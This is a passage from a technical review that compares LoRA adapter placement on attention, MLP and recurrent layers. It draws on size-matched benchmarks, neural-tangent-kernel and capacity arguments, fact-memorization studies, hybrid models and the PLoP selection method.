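| MLP-only, rank 256 | 453.0M | 486.9M | 0.49B |
| All-linear, rank 256 | 671.1M | 704.97M | 0.70B |

Each of the four published counts fits only if the output matrix is included. The published counts alone also suggest that the attention-only and MLP-only configurations share an adapter, because at rank 256 their counts sum to 0.74 billion, while the all-linear count is only 0.70 billion.

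This is still an inference, because the input embedding matrix has the same dimensions and would give the same numbers. The output matrix is more likely because Tinker, the company's training service, has a setting named "train_unembed". That setting is listed in *Is Attention Enough?* (2026), an independent experiment run on Tinker.

If the inference is right, the "attention-only" run also included the shared adapter, and the comparison slightly favoured attention. The shared adapter would have had rank 256 (33.9 million parameters) in the attention run and rank 128 (16.9 million) in the MLP run. The attention run had 4% fewer parameters than the MLP run if the shared adapter is excluded, and 4% more if it is included. Neither difference could plausibly have decided the result.

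The two adapters also had different multipliers. With $\alpha$ fixed at 32, the ratio $\alpha/r$ was 0.125 for attention and 0.25 for the MLP. This sounds like a handicap for attention, but Thinking Machines gives a reason why it should matter little at first. The adapter's contribution can be written as

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top},$$

where $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i$ is a row of $A$. This is $\alpha$ times an average of $r$ terms. All the terms start from the same random distribution, so each has the same expected value after the first training step. Doubling the rank halves the weight on each term and doubles the number of terms, and the expected update stays the same. In practice, the company found that the learning curves for different ranks were so close early on that it suspected a bug.

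Later in training, the argument weakens. With the Adam optimizer, two quantities determine how LoRA trains:

$$\alpha \cdot s \cdot \eta_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s}{\eta_A}.$$

Here $s$ is the size of the random initial values of $A$, and $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the learning rates of the two matrices. The first quantity sets the size of the early updates, and the second sets how many steps it takes to move $A$ well away from its initial values. Both matrices usually share one learning rate, so a sweep changes the two quantities together. It therefore covers only one path through the two-dimensional space of their values, and a placement's best setting might lie off that path.

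It is hard to rule out $\alpha$ entirely as the cause. Thinking Machines could not improve on $\alpha = 32$, whereas Biderman and colleagues did far better at rank 256 with $\alpha = 512$, using different data and a different optimizer, LionW. But attention-only lost under both conventions, so $\alpha$ could explain the result only if it hurt attention in both setups, which seems unlikely.

### Too little capacity, or slower learning?

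Thinking Machines' results on rank also suggest that a shortage of parameters isn't the only reason attention-only adapters do worse. High-rank LoRA followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning, and lower-rank adapters followed it until they ran out of capacity, then fell behind. If attention-only adapters were merely short of parameters, they should also keep pace at first and fall behind later. Instead, the company reports that they learn more slowly even on very small datasets.

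The post cites earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and gives an estimate of around 1 bit of information per token for a typical language dataset. At those rates, an adapter with 0.25 billion parameters could memorize roughly 500 million tokens. The 2-bit figure is an upper limit, because it comes from synthetic data and very long training. Even so, a subset of 10,000 examples, the size that Thinking Machines used in another of its OpenThoughts3 experiments, would fill the adapter only if the examples averaged 50,000 tokens each.

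The Tulu3 runs lasted for one pass, so they show which placement was ahead by then, but not whether an attention-only adapter would catch up with more training. It might, since Fomenko and colleagues found that theirs often needed several passes. Attention-only still came last in the longer runs in Biderman and colleagues' earlier draft, but those runs lacked a separate learning-rate sweep. Neither group published a long, size-matched comparison in which each placement had its own tuned learning rate.

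### The PEFT benchmark

The Thinking Machines post prompted a quick outside test. Hugging Face maintains a public benchmark for its peft library that fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B on MetaMathQA and tests it on GSM8K. The base model has had no instruction tuning, so it must learn the answer format as well as the reasoning. In pull request 2845 to PEFT's *Method comparison*, a contributor replaced the benchmark's default targets, q and v, with gate, up and down. The contributor chose rank 10 for the MLP because it gives almost the same number of parameters as rank 32 on q and v. The pull request also reports MLP results at other ranks:

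| Target modules | Rank | Trainable parameters | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, v | 32 | 9.18M | 48.2 |
| gate, up, down | 8 | 7.57M | 50.3 |
| gate, up, down | 10 | 9.46M | 51.3 |
| gate, up, down | 12 | 11.35M | 52.2 |
| gate, up, down | 32 | 30.28M | 54.8 |

At nearly equal size, the MLP adapter scored 3.1 points higher than the attention adapter. Even at rank 8, with about 18% fewer parameters, it was 2.1 points ahead. Comparing both adapters at rank 32 would have shown a gap of 6.6 points, more than half of which disappears when the sizes match.

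A gap of 3.1 points is about 41 of the 1,319 test problems. For two scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to get the same questions right. One pair of runs would therefore be weak evidence. But scores rise steadily across the four MLP ranks, and all four are above the attention score, so luck is a less convincing explanation.

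The attention adapter also followed the narrow 2021 recipe, which adapts only q and v. Adapting all four attention matrices at rank 16 would have used the same 9.18 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this could have helped a little. The test therefore shows that adapting the MLP beats adapting q and v on this task at equal size, but not that it beats adapting all four attention matrices.

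Tuning is a larger concern than adapter size. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026), a review of the same benchmark, reports scores of 48.1% for ordinary LoRA and 53.2% for a rank-stabilized version. Rank-stabilized LoRA divides $\alpha$ by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself, which makes the multiplier on the adapter's output 5.7 times larger at rank 32. The two runs differed by only 0.1 gigabytes in peak memory, so they probably adapted the same modules. If so, rescaling the adapter gained 5.1 points, more than moving it to the MLP did.

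The default attention adapter may have been undertrained. Hugging Face acknowledges that its settings may favour some methods over others, because an exhaustive search across so many methods would be difficult. Testing whether the MLP adapter still leads would require training both placements with the better scaling and a learning-rate sweep.

The pull request's measurements also complicate the claim that MLP adapters need almost no extra memory. Peak memory rose from 20.74 to 23.02 gigabytes, about 11%, although the parameter counts matched, and changing the MLP rank had a negligible effect. The likely cause is the intermediate values that training must keep to compute gradients. The input to the down matrix is 8,192 numbers wide in this model, against 3,072 for the inputs to q and v. Counting adapter parameters and optimizer statistics, as in the QLoRA memory argument, leaves out the memory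 these values use.

### Independent runs with mixed results

Attempts to reproduce the Thinking Machines experiments have mostly focused on the comparison with full fine-tuning. In its reproduction guide, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning and found that all-linear LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found the same for Qwen3-4B with small amounts of data, and confirmed that LoRA's best learning rate is around ten times that of full fine-tuning. These results support the overall recipe but provide little evidence about whether it needs the MLP adapters.

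*Is Attention Enough?* tested placement and found no conclusive difference between adapting only the attention projections and adapting all seven matrices. It trained Qwen3-8B with rank-8 adapters on 25,348 worked mathematics solutions, trying three learning rates for each placement. Both placements did best at the same rate. Across three random seeds, attention-only averaged 90.55% on GSM8K and all-linear averaged 90.09%, a difference of six problems. The author had decided in advance to treat any difference under one percentage point as inconclusive.

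The validation losses were even closer, at 0.33630 for attention-only and 0.33634 for all-linear. Here the all-linear adapter had the size advantage, at 2.8 times as large, but this made no measurable difference. After the first pass through the data, the all-linear adapter's validation loss rose faster, which looks like overfitting.

Qwen3-8B may have had little left to learn, since it already scored 84.5% before training. Thinking Machines chose Llama-3.1-8B over Qwen models for its reinforcement learning runs on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics performance, which makes it harder to see what later training adds. *Is Attention Enough?* also had no MLP-only arm, so it doesn't show whether MLP adapters alone would have done equally well. Its result still conflicts with the simplest version of the claim, that leaving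 out the MLP always hurts performance.

*LoRA Insights*, a smaller personal project, trained models on a cleaned version of Alpaca and found no consistent winner. The library's default target modules beat all-layer adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, but Qwen 2.5 3B did better with adapters on every layer. The Qwen results also varied more across configurations, so this is weak evidence either way.

### Does attention add anything to the MLP?

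The main studies rank attention-only last but disagree about whether adding attention adapters to MLP adapters helps. Biderman and colleagues ranked all-linear above MLP-only in an earlier draft, while Thinking Machines found the two roughly equal. Thinking Machines also cites QLoRA for the ranking, from best to worst, of all-linear, MLP-only and attention-only, but QLoRA has no table of scores by placement, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

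The company cites Biderman and colleagues as agreeing that adding attention adapters gives no further gain over MLP adapters alone. That claim is stronger than both what the earlier draft supports and the finding that MLP-only adapters give *most* of the gain.

Adapter size may explain much of the disagreement. At equal rank, all-linear placement has more parameters than MLP-only. Adding attention makes the adapter inside the blocks 48% larger in Llama-3.1-8B and 72% larger in Llama-2-7B. In the earlier draft, where the gate stayed frozen, it more than doubled the adapter's size. Biderman and colleagues also found that higher ranks helped a lot on code, so extra parameters were probably useful on that task regardless of placement. Thinking Machines compared placements at rank 256, where LoRA already did about as well as full fine-tuning on Tulu3, so attention adapters had little room to improve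 the results.

Learning-rate tuning could also have contributed. Biderman and colleagues chose their learning rate using all-linear adapters, which gave that placement an advantage over both MLP-only and attention-only. Thinking Machines tuned each placement separately and saw no difference.

A fair test would hold the total adapter size constant and tune the learning rate for each configuration. In Llama-2-7B, all-linear adapters at rank 16 have 40.0 million parameters and MLP-only adapters at rank 28 have 40.6 million. If the all-linear adapters still scored higher on code, the attention adapters would be contributing something that extra MLP rank does not. None of the three groups has published that comparison.

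## Why would feed-forward adapters learn more?

An attention-only adapter can finish with a higher loss than an MLP-only one even when it has as many parameters and a learning rate tuned for it. One explanation is based on the gradients that each placement can use, another on how much information an adapter can hold, and a third on the idea that language models store facts in their feed-forward layers. Existing experiments can partly distinguish between these explanations.

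### Gradients as a measure of similarity

Thinking Machines bases its explanation on the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of how much training on one token changes the model's prediction of another. For token $i$, let

$$g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{preceding text}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the trained parameters. The kernel's entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product $K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j$.

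One step of plain gradient descent on token $j$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves $\theta$ by $\eta g_j$, so to a first approximation the log-probability of token $i$ rises by $\eta K(i,j)$. When $K(i,j)$ is large and positive, learning one token also makes the other more likely. Two training methods with the same kernel $K$ should learn the same things at the same pace, as long as the approximation holds.

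The gradient has one block of numbers per weight matrix, so the kernel is a sum with one term per module. Let a module compute $y = Wx$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $y$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $\delta x^{\top}$, and the module's term is

$$(\delta_i x_i^{\top}) \cdot (\delta_j x_j^{\top}) = (\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)(x_i \cdot x_j).$$

The term is large when the two tokens give the module similar inputs and would gain from similar changes to its output. (In a real transformer, a token's probability depends on many positions, so the term becomes a sum of such products.)

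With a LoRA adapter, the module computes $y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$. The gradient for $B$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\delta (Ax)^{\top}$. The gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so it is zero at the start, and the term becomes

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 (\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)(Ax_i \cdot Ax_j).$$

Apart from a constant, the only change is that $Ax_i \cdot Ax_j$ replaces $x_i \cdot x_j$. If the entries of $A$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average value of $Ax_i \cdot Ax_j$ is $r s^2 (x_i \cdot x_j)$, so the random projection preserves the similarity of the inputs on average, up to scale. After rescaling, the typical error is roughly $1/\sqrt{r}$ of the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is 25% at rank 16 and 6% at rank 256. At rank 1, the estimate for a single module is nearly useless, but an all-linear adapter on Llama-3.1-8B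 adds up 224 such estimates, and much of the error can cancel.

The scale differs somewhat between modules. Standard initialization makes $s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{d_{in}}$, and the down matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has an input 3.5 times as wide as the other matrices, so LoRA shrinks that matrix's term in the kernel 3.5 times as much. Even with adapters on every matrix, LoRA's kernel is therefore a reweighted version of the full fine-tuning kernel.

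Freezing the MLP has a much larger effect because it removes the MLP's terms from the sum. Raising the rank of the attention adapters makes $Ax_i \cdot Ax_j$ a better estimate for q, k, v and o, but it can't restore the terms for gate, up and down. This would explain why attention-only placement still did worse in the size-matched comparison despite its extra rank, and why it was slower even on tiny datasets.

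### How much do the missing terms matter?

The argument requires the MLP terms to be large and to connect tokens differently from the attention terms. If the attention terms gave the same pattern of similarities as the whole kernel and were merely smaller, a higher learning rate would make up the difference, and Thinking Machines tuned the rate for each placement. The post doesn't examine whether the MLP terms connect tokens differently.

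Thinking Machines reasons that a layer with more weights usually contributes more to the kernel because it adds more products to the sum. Adam's behavior gives this some support. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig et al., 2022) shows that early in training, Adam behaves much like a simpler rule that moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Under that rule, a step on a token changes that token's log-probability by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. The MLP holds about 81% of the weights in each block of Llama-3.1-8B, so in full fine-tuning it would contribute about 81% of that sum if its gradients were typically as large as those in attention, which would need to be measured.

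*Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) describes such a measurement. Before training, it computes the average squared gradient of each weight matrix over individual samples, which is essentially the matrix's average contribution to the kernel's diagonal. It then chooses where to put an adapter based on the gradient that would reach an adapter on each matrix. Thinking Machines reports no such measurement for its own models, so its claim about the MLP terms rests on parameter counts.

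The layers with the most parameters are not always the best LoRA target. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) studied two hybrid models, which mix attention with recurrent or state-space layers, and found that attention was the best target even though it held a minority of the parameters. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) challenges the case for feed-forward layers more directly. It used reinforcement learning to train half of the attention heads in three models, updating their weights directly rather than through LoRA. This often matched or beat training the whole model, so a kernel with no MLP terms was evidently good enough in those experiments.

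The kernel argument also assumes that fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. Malladi and colleagues require each step to change the output roughly in proportion to the gradient, and the gradients to stay close to their values before training. In their experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often met these conditions when a prompt turned the task into predicting a masked word. But they focused on classification with little data, which is very different from a full pass through Tulu3. They also cite concurrent work showing that no kernel can, in general, describe the later stages of training with Adam when batches are large.

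LoRA departs from the second condition by construction, since the gradient for $A$ grows as $B$ grows. Thinking Machines found that by the end of the Tulu3 and OpenThoughts3 runs, the $B$ matrices had larger spectral norms than the $A$ matrices (the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). The kernel at initialization is therefore a reasonable explanation for a slow start but a weaker one for the gap that remains after thousands of steps, although an early lead could persist.

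### Counting bits

Attention adapters may run out of capacity. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which trained models on synthetic facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated how much they stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits. Both figures are for whole language models, and an adapter beside frozen weights may have a different capacity per parameter.

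Reinforcement learning is a clean test because it supplies so little information. In the Thinking Machines experiment on MATH, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. The training update for each attempt is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its advantage, a single number that measures how far the reward exceeded the average for that problem. The gradient comes from the model's own output, so only the reward provides information about which answers are correct. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit, so the whole run supplies at most about 320,000 bits.

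An attention-only adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 0.85 million parameters at rank 1. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 1.7 million bits, more than five times the ceiling. Attention-only still did worse than MLP-only in this setting, so limited capacity can't be the whole reason.

Limited capacity also doesn't seem to explain why attention adapters learn less in supervised training on code. A model that assigns probability $p$ to a token can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total loss in bits over a first pass through a dataset is the length of a compressed copy, and an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize it. Biderman and colleagues trained on the 73 million tokens of Magicoder, which come to roughly 73 million bits at the typical rate of 1 bit per token. Their rank-256 attention adapter had 268 million parameters, enough to store about 537 million bits, but it still scored below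 the MLP adapter.

These sums are not very reliable, however, because adapters in practice can store far less than 2 bits per parameter. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained all-linear adapters on Llama-3.1-8B to adopt up to 14,000 tokens of false statements. Even if each token were drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, at 17 bits each, that would be only 238,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-2 adapter, which has 5.2 million parameters, should hold more than 40 times as much, yet results kept improving from rank 2 to rank 1,024. Each run lasted 1,500 steps, and the 2-bit estimate assumes much longer training.

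The same mismatch appears in code training. An all-linear adapter at rank 64 should have had enough capacity to store the Magicoder dataset more than four times over, but Biderman and colleagues gained another eight points on HumanEval by raising the rank to 256. Higher rank must therefore help training in some way that the bit count doesn't measure. The count shows that an attention adapter could in principle store what it needs, but not whether ordinary training can get it to do so.

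Capacity could explain why feed-forward adapters learn more than attention adapters of the same size only if an attention parameter holds less than an MLP parameter. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compared the two while testing a method that updates a model's weights without changing the file it ships in. It measured 117 bits per million trainable parameters for attention and 118 for the MLP. These figures are nearly equal, but both are far below 2 bits per parameter, so this method is a poor stand-in for ordinary LoRA.

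An adapter with ample capacity can also fail because its parameters are in the wrong place. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) shows this in a toy two-layer network. When the desired change consisted of a few large entries, training a well-chosen 2% of $B$ nearly matched full LoRA, while training a random half barely helped. When the change was spread out, random and informed choices did about equally well. The paper likens the concentrated case to reinforcement learning. If the important changes in a real model were concentrated in the MLP, attention-only training would fall short regardless of its capacity. The toy network has no attention layers, so the experiment can't test this.

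### What full fine-tuning changes in each matrix

Another approach is to look at how full fine-tuning changes the weights. Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights of Llama-2-7B from its weights after full fine-tuning on Python code. They split each matrix of differences into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size, and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the variance.

Even the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, needed 10 to 100 times as many pieces as a typical LoRA rank. The number rose as training continued to 20 billion tokens. It was higher for MLP matrices than for attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

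Full fine-tuning evidently makes more varied changes in the MLP than in attention, and an attention-only adapter can't copy the MLP changes directly. But higher-rank changes are also harder for a low-rank adapter to copy, so at equal rank, an MLP adapter could reproduce a smaller share of the change in its matrix than an attention adapter could in its own. The result therefore supports including the MLP more than it supports expecting a small MLP adapter to be enough.

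The shape of the matrices may account for part of the difference. A 4,096-wide square matrix of random noise needs about half of its 4,096 singular values to explain 90% of its variance, while a noise matrix with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B's MLP matrices needs about 70%. Random noise is a plausible comparison because Biderman and colleagues found that adding a little of it to a weight matrix gives a spectrum similar to that of a fine-tuned one.

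Biderman and colleagues made these measurements only for continued pretraining, in which the model reads billions of tokens of raw text. They caution that instruction tuning may produce changes of lower rank, and that the rank needed to reconstruct a weight change may exceed the rank needed to perform the task. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) examined LLaMA3-8B after supervised tuning on common-sense questions. In both attention and MLP matrices, the largest singular values grew and the rest hardly changed. However, these are the singular values of the full weight matrices, not of the change made by training, and a high-rank change can barely alter the full matrix's spectrum, as happened in Biderman and colleagues' data.

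For preference tuning, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that updates in an 8B model trained with DPO averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Because every matrix is close to the maximum, rank can hardly distinguish attention from the MLP, and it doesn't show how much of the update matters. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) found that a small set of leading directions accounted for most of the behaviour, although the weaker directions seemed necessary for learning its full range.

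### Feed-forward layers as stores of facts

The third explanation is based on what the MLP computes. In a Llama-style model, each hidden unit in the MLP takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its rows of the gate and up matrices. The results determine how much of the unit's column in the down matrix the layer adds to the residual stream. A unit can therefore work like an entry in a lookup table, matching a pattern and writing an associated output. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 such units in every block. An adapter on these matrices can change both the patterns and the outputs, which seems like a natural way to add a fact.

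Back and colleagues tested this with two kinds of new information. PhoneBook contains invented names and telephone numbers, and the model must reproduce a number exactly. CounterFact contains statements that contradict what the model learned in pretraining, such as "Paris is in Italy", and measures how often the model adopts the new version. They trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B with varying amounts of material, at ranks from 8 to 64 for PhoneBook and from 2 to 64 for CounterFact. MLP-only adapters beat attention-only adapters in every setting.

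However, they compared the placements at equal rank, so the MLP adapter had about twice as many parameters. This imbalance matters more here than in most experiments because their other results show that memorization improves with rank. Some low-rank PhoneBook runs with restricted placements also failed to train reliably, so a few of the differences may reflect unstable training.

In the same paper, adapters on the first 16 blocks generally memorized more than equally large adapters on the last 16, and on CounterFact they occasionally beat adapters on all 32. An adapter's position in the model can evidently affect memorization even when parameter count is fixed, which makes it more plausible that the difference between attention and the MLP isn't due to size alone.

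Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, used more realistic material. They trained a separate adapter for each of 20 stories from NarrativeQA and 20 patient records from LongHealth, using questions and answers that the model had generated from the document. They then tested each adapter on other questions while removing more and more of the document from the model's context. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with rank-16 adapters trained using DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

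Attention-only adapters were consistently the weakest, trailing MLP-only adapters by 0.02 to 0.09 in RougeL, the word-overlap score that QLoRA also used. The standard MLP adapter raised the score by about 0.13 to 0.21 when the model was given none of the document, so an attention-only adapter must have stored a fair amount too.

Again, the attention adapters were smaller. But all-linear adapters, which were larger than MLP-only ones, gave no consistent improvement. With no document in context, MLP-only scored 0.207 and all-linear 0.208 on NarrativeQA, and 0.231 and 0.221 on LongHealth. Either the MLP adapters already had enough parameters, or extra parameters on attention were of little use for this task.

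*In-Cell Learning* suggests that the type of knowledge may matter. Attention and the MLP stored almost the same number of bits per parameter. But at least on the paper's real-world text, the model could combine two learned facts to answer a question only when the updates were in the MLP.

### From phone numbers to style

It's less clear whether this applies to instruction tuning, which mostly teaches a model to answer in a certain form and tone, using knowledge it already has. Fact storage doesn't easily explain some of the results in the previous section. In reinforcement learning on MATH, the model is scored on its own attempts and given no new facts, but attention-only LoRA still did worse. On Tulu3, the model saw each example only once, so memorizing a fact could lower the loss only if the fact appeared again in other examples. Most of the improvement must have come from patterns shared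 by many responses.

In the document experiments, Zuo and colleagues compared several ways of training on the same documents. With no document in context, adapters trained on questions and answers scored about 0.19 to 0.26, while those trained to predict the document's text scored close to the untrained model. Exposure to the facts was not enough, because the adapter also had to learn to produce an answer when given a question. That is closer to instruction tuning than the phrase "store of facts" implies.

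An attention-only adapter may also be able to change style without storing much, because it can use the frozen MLPs. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) placed adapters only on q, k and v, then intervened on the output of each attention and MLP block to measure how much of the change in the model's predictions passed through it. On average, 58.4% passed through the MLPs, and the share stayed between 57.3% and 59.5% on four datasets that included dialogue, code, and text in Chinese and English. If a pretrained model can already write politely or in numbered steps, new attention weights might be enough to make it do so. But the adapter itself has to supply a fact the model has never seen, such as a new telephone number.

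## When do attention-only or narrower placements do as well?

In ordinary transformers, MLP adapters usually learn more than attention adapters of similar size, but in some experiments attention-only placement did as well or better. In others, a method that first measures the model selected a few types of matrix, or even a single matrix, and adapters placed only there matched adapters spread over the whole network.

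### Hybrid models

The recurrent layers in a hybrid model update a fixed-size summary of the text with every token, instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. LoRA users can target the matrices in these layers as well as those in the attention and feed-forward layers.

*Where Should LoRA Go?* compared placements in two small hybrid models that combine attention with recurrence. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 sequential layers use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet, and the other six use attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 blocks feeds the same input to an attention branch and a recurrent branch (a state-space layer called Mamba-2), then adds their outputs. Both models also have MLPs, and attention makes up only 4.4% of Qwen's parameters and 6.4% of Falcon's.

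Each adapter had rank 16 and made three passes through 2,000 examples of grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), coding instructions (CodeAlpaca) or general conversation (UltraChat). Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 29.7% on GSM8K and Falcon 38.3%. Afterwards, they scored as follows:

| Model and adapted layers | Trainable parameters | GSM8K after mathematics (%) | After code (%) | After conversation (%) |
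|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, attention | 1.08M | 39.8 | 18.4 | 25.8 |
| Qwen, MLP | 5.31M | 38.3 | 20.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, recurrent | 4.43M | 14.8 | 10.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen, attention and MLP | 6.39M | 14.8 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| Qwen, all three | 10.82M | 37.5 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Falcon, attention | 2.21M | 55.5 | 39.1 | 48.4 |
| Falcon, MLP | 5.31M | 50.8 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
| Falcon, recurrent | 2.52M | 46.9 | 32.0 | 48.8 |
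| Falcon, attention and MLP | 7.52M | 49.2 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| Falcon, all three | 11.47M | 50.4 | 35.9 | 43.0 |

Attention-only placement gained the most from mathematics training in both models. It used a tenth of the parameters of full placement in Qwen and about a fifth in Falcon.

Attention-only's lead over MLP-only is small, though. The GSM8K scores come from only 128 to 256 problems, so the lead is two to four problems in Qwen and six to twelve in Falcon. Even with 256 problems, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is about 4.4 points. Each placement also had only one training run, and all of them used the same learning rate, 0.0002. The safest reading is that the two placements tied, which is still an exception to the usual pattern because the MLP adapters were 2.4 times as large as the attention adapters in Falcon and 4.9 times as large in Qwen.

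Adapting only the recurrent layers halved Qwen's GSM8K score but raised Falcon's by 8.6 points. *Where Should LoRA Go?* attributes this to how the layers connect. In Qwen, a change to a recurrent layer alters the input to every attention layer after it. In Falcon, the recurrent and attention branches of a block receive the same input, so changing one doesn't alter the other's input within that block. The change still affects later blocks, because the next block receives the sum of both branches.

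The two models also use different recurrent mechanisms, and the study left some of Falcon's recurrent matrices without adapters because adapting them had made early runs unstable. Adapting Falcon's recurrent branch was therefore safe only with the riskiest matrices left out. Because the study compared only one model of each design, it is hard to attribute the difference to the layout.

Recurrent adapters weren't always harmful in Qwen either. With adapters on the attention, MLP and recurrent layers, Qwen scored 37.5%, close to its MLP-only score. Adapters on attention alone or MLP alone raised the score by more than eight points, but adapters on both cut it to 14.8%. *Where Should LoRA Go?* suggests that, with the recurrent layers frozen, the two sets of adapters pulled the model towards incompatible representations. The paper rules out a failed training run because the model's other scores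 stayed normal.

Those other scores come from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice tests, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution and finish with a number. A model that had started to ramble or misformat its answers could lose many points on GSM8K and none on the other tests. Checking this would require reading the outputs. After conversation training, MLP-only and full placement fell almost as low, so the collapse is also less distinctive than it looks.

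### The same combination in a larger hybrid

In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) tried attention and MLP adapters together in Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model from the same family. In their task, the model receives a car advert and one item from that car's catalogue, such as cruise control, and must return the words in the advert that express the item, if there are any.

A model with 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers scored 64.54% on F1 with adapters on all its linear matrices. F1 here combines the share of returned phrases that were exactly right with the share of correct phrases the model found. Removing the recurrent adapters, which left the recurrent layers frozen, barely changed the score (64.49%) and reduced the number of trainable parameters from 30.5 million to 21.2 million.

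The tie comes from one of the three ways Ventirozos and colleagues split their data. Their noise estimate of about 0.1 points comes from generating answers repeatedly with the same weights, so it doesn't include variation between training runs. They did no hyperparameter search. Both versions had adapters on every MLP, so the result supports leaving adapters off the recurrent layers but isn't evidence for attention-only placement.

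### What the hybrids forgot

The last two columns of the hybrid table measure forgetting, because those models were trained on conversation or code rather than mathematics. After conversation training, Qwen lost 3.9 points on GSM8K with attention-only adapters and 15.6 with full placement. Falcon improved with every placement, by 10.1 points with attention-only adapters and 4.7 with full placement. After code training, Falcon gained 0.8 points with attention-only adapters and lost 6.3 with MLP-only ones.

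*Where Should LoRA Go?* concludes that attention-only adapters forget least in both designs, but its results for Qwen after code training are an exception. Qwen lost 11.3 points on GSM8K with attention-only adapters, 9.4 with MLP-only adapters and 7.0 with adapters on the recurrent layers and MLPs. No placement in either model changed a score on the three multiple-choice tests by more than 4.3 points, so almost all the evidence on forgetting comes from GSM8K.

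A more basic problem is that the study doesn't show how much code these models learned. None of them solved more than 0.6% of the HumanEval problems, so the study dropped that test, and it didn't test conversation at all. A model that learns little from fine-tuning usually also forgets little, so the attention adapters may have preserved mathematical ability only because they changed the model less.

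### PLoP: adapting the least-aligned matrices

Instead of settling on attention or the MLP in advance, a user can measure the model on the task and choose from the results. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, do this with a score that needs no gradients. For a matrix $W$ that receives the vector $z$ from some text, the score is

$$\text{NFN} = \frac{\lVert Wz \rVert}{\lVert W\tilde z \rVert},$$

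where $\tilde z$ is a random vector of the same length as $z$. (NFN stands for normalized feature norm.) A score near 1 means that $W$ treats the text much as it would treat noise. A higher score means that $W$ amplifies this kind of input more than it amplifies random directions.

The reason to expect high scores after training comes from the simplified form of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, here $a$. After one such step on the same text, the output becomes

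$$W_{\text{new}}\,z = Wz - a\,\lVert z \rVert_1\,\text{sign}(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output and $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $z$. Every entry of the output moves by the same amount. Early in training, the directions of these moves have little to do with the current output, so they tend to make it longer, just as random steps tend to take a walker away from the starting point. For the random vector $\tilde z$, the contributions mostly cancel and its output hardly grows. The ratio therefore rises for inputs like those in the training data. Hayou and colleagues prove that the output grows in this way for linear networks.

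The selection takes three steps:

1. Run a sample of the task's text through the model and compute the average squared score of each matrix. One forward pass over 200 short sequences was enough.
2. Average the results over all layers for each type of matrix, such as query or down.
3. Put adapters on the types with the lowest averages. In the experiments, this meant three of the seven types.

On mathematics text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's query and key matrices scored about 2.6 and its gate matrices 1.4. The other four types scored between 0.90 and 1.11, and the method selected three of them: value and output from attention, and down from the MLP. This selection fits Hu and colleagues' WikiSQL results, where value and output were the best single matrices.

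The step from score to placement is an intuition. A low score suggests that pretraining has done little to fit the matrix to this kind of text, so an adapter may have more to add. But one could also argue that the best-aligned matrices matter most to the task and should get the adapters. Hayou and colleagues tested this reversed choice too. They trained two small Qwen3 models on MetaMathQA, trying five learning rates for each placement, and got these GSM8K scores:

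| Placement | Qwen3-0.6B: parameters | Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B: parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLoP's choice | 21.8M | 63.8 | 43.9M | 75.4 |
| MLP-only | 22.0M | 63.3 | 44.0M | 75.0 |
| Reversed choice (gate, k, q) | 16.5M | 60.6 | 27.5M | 74.6 |
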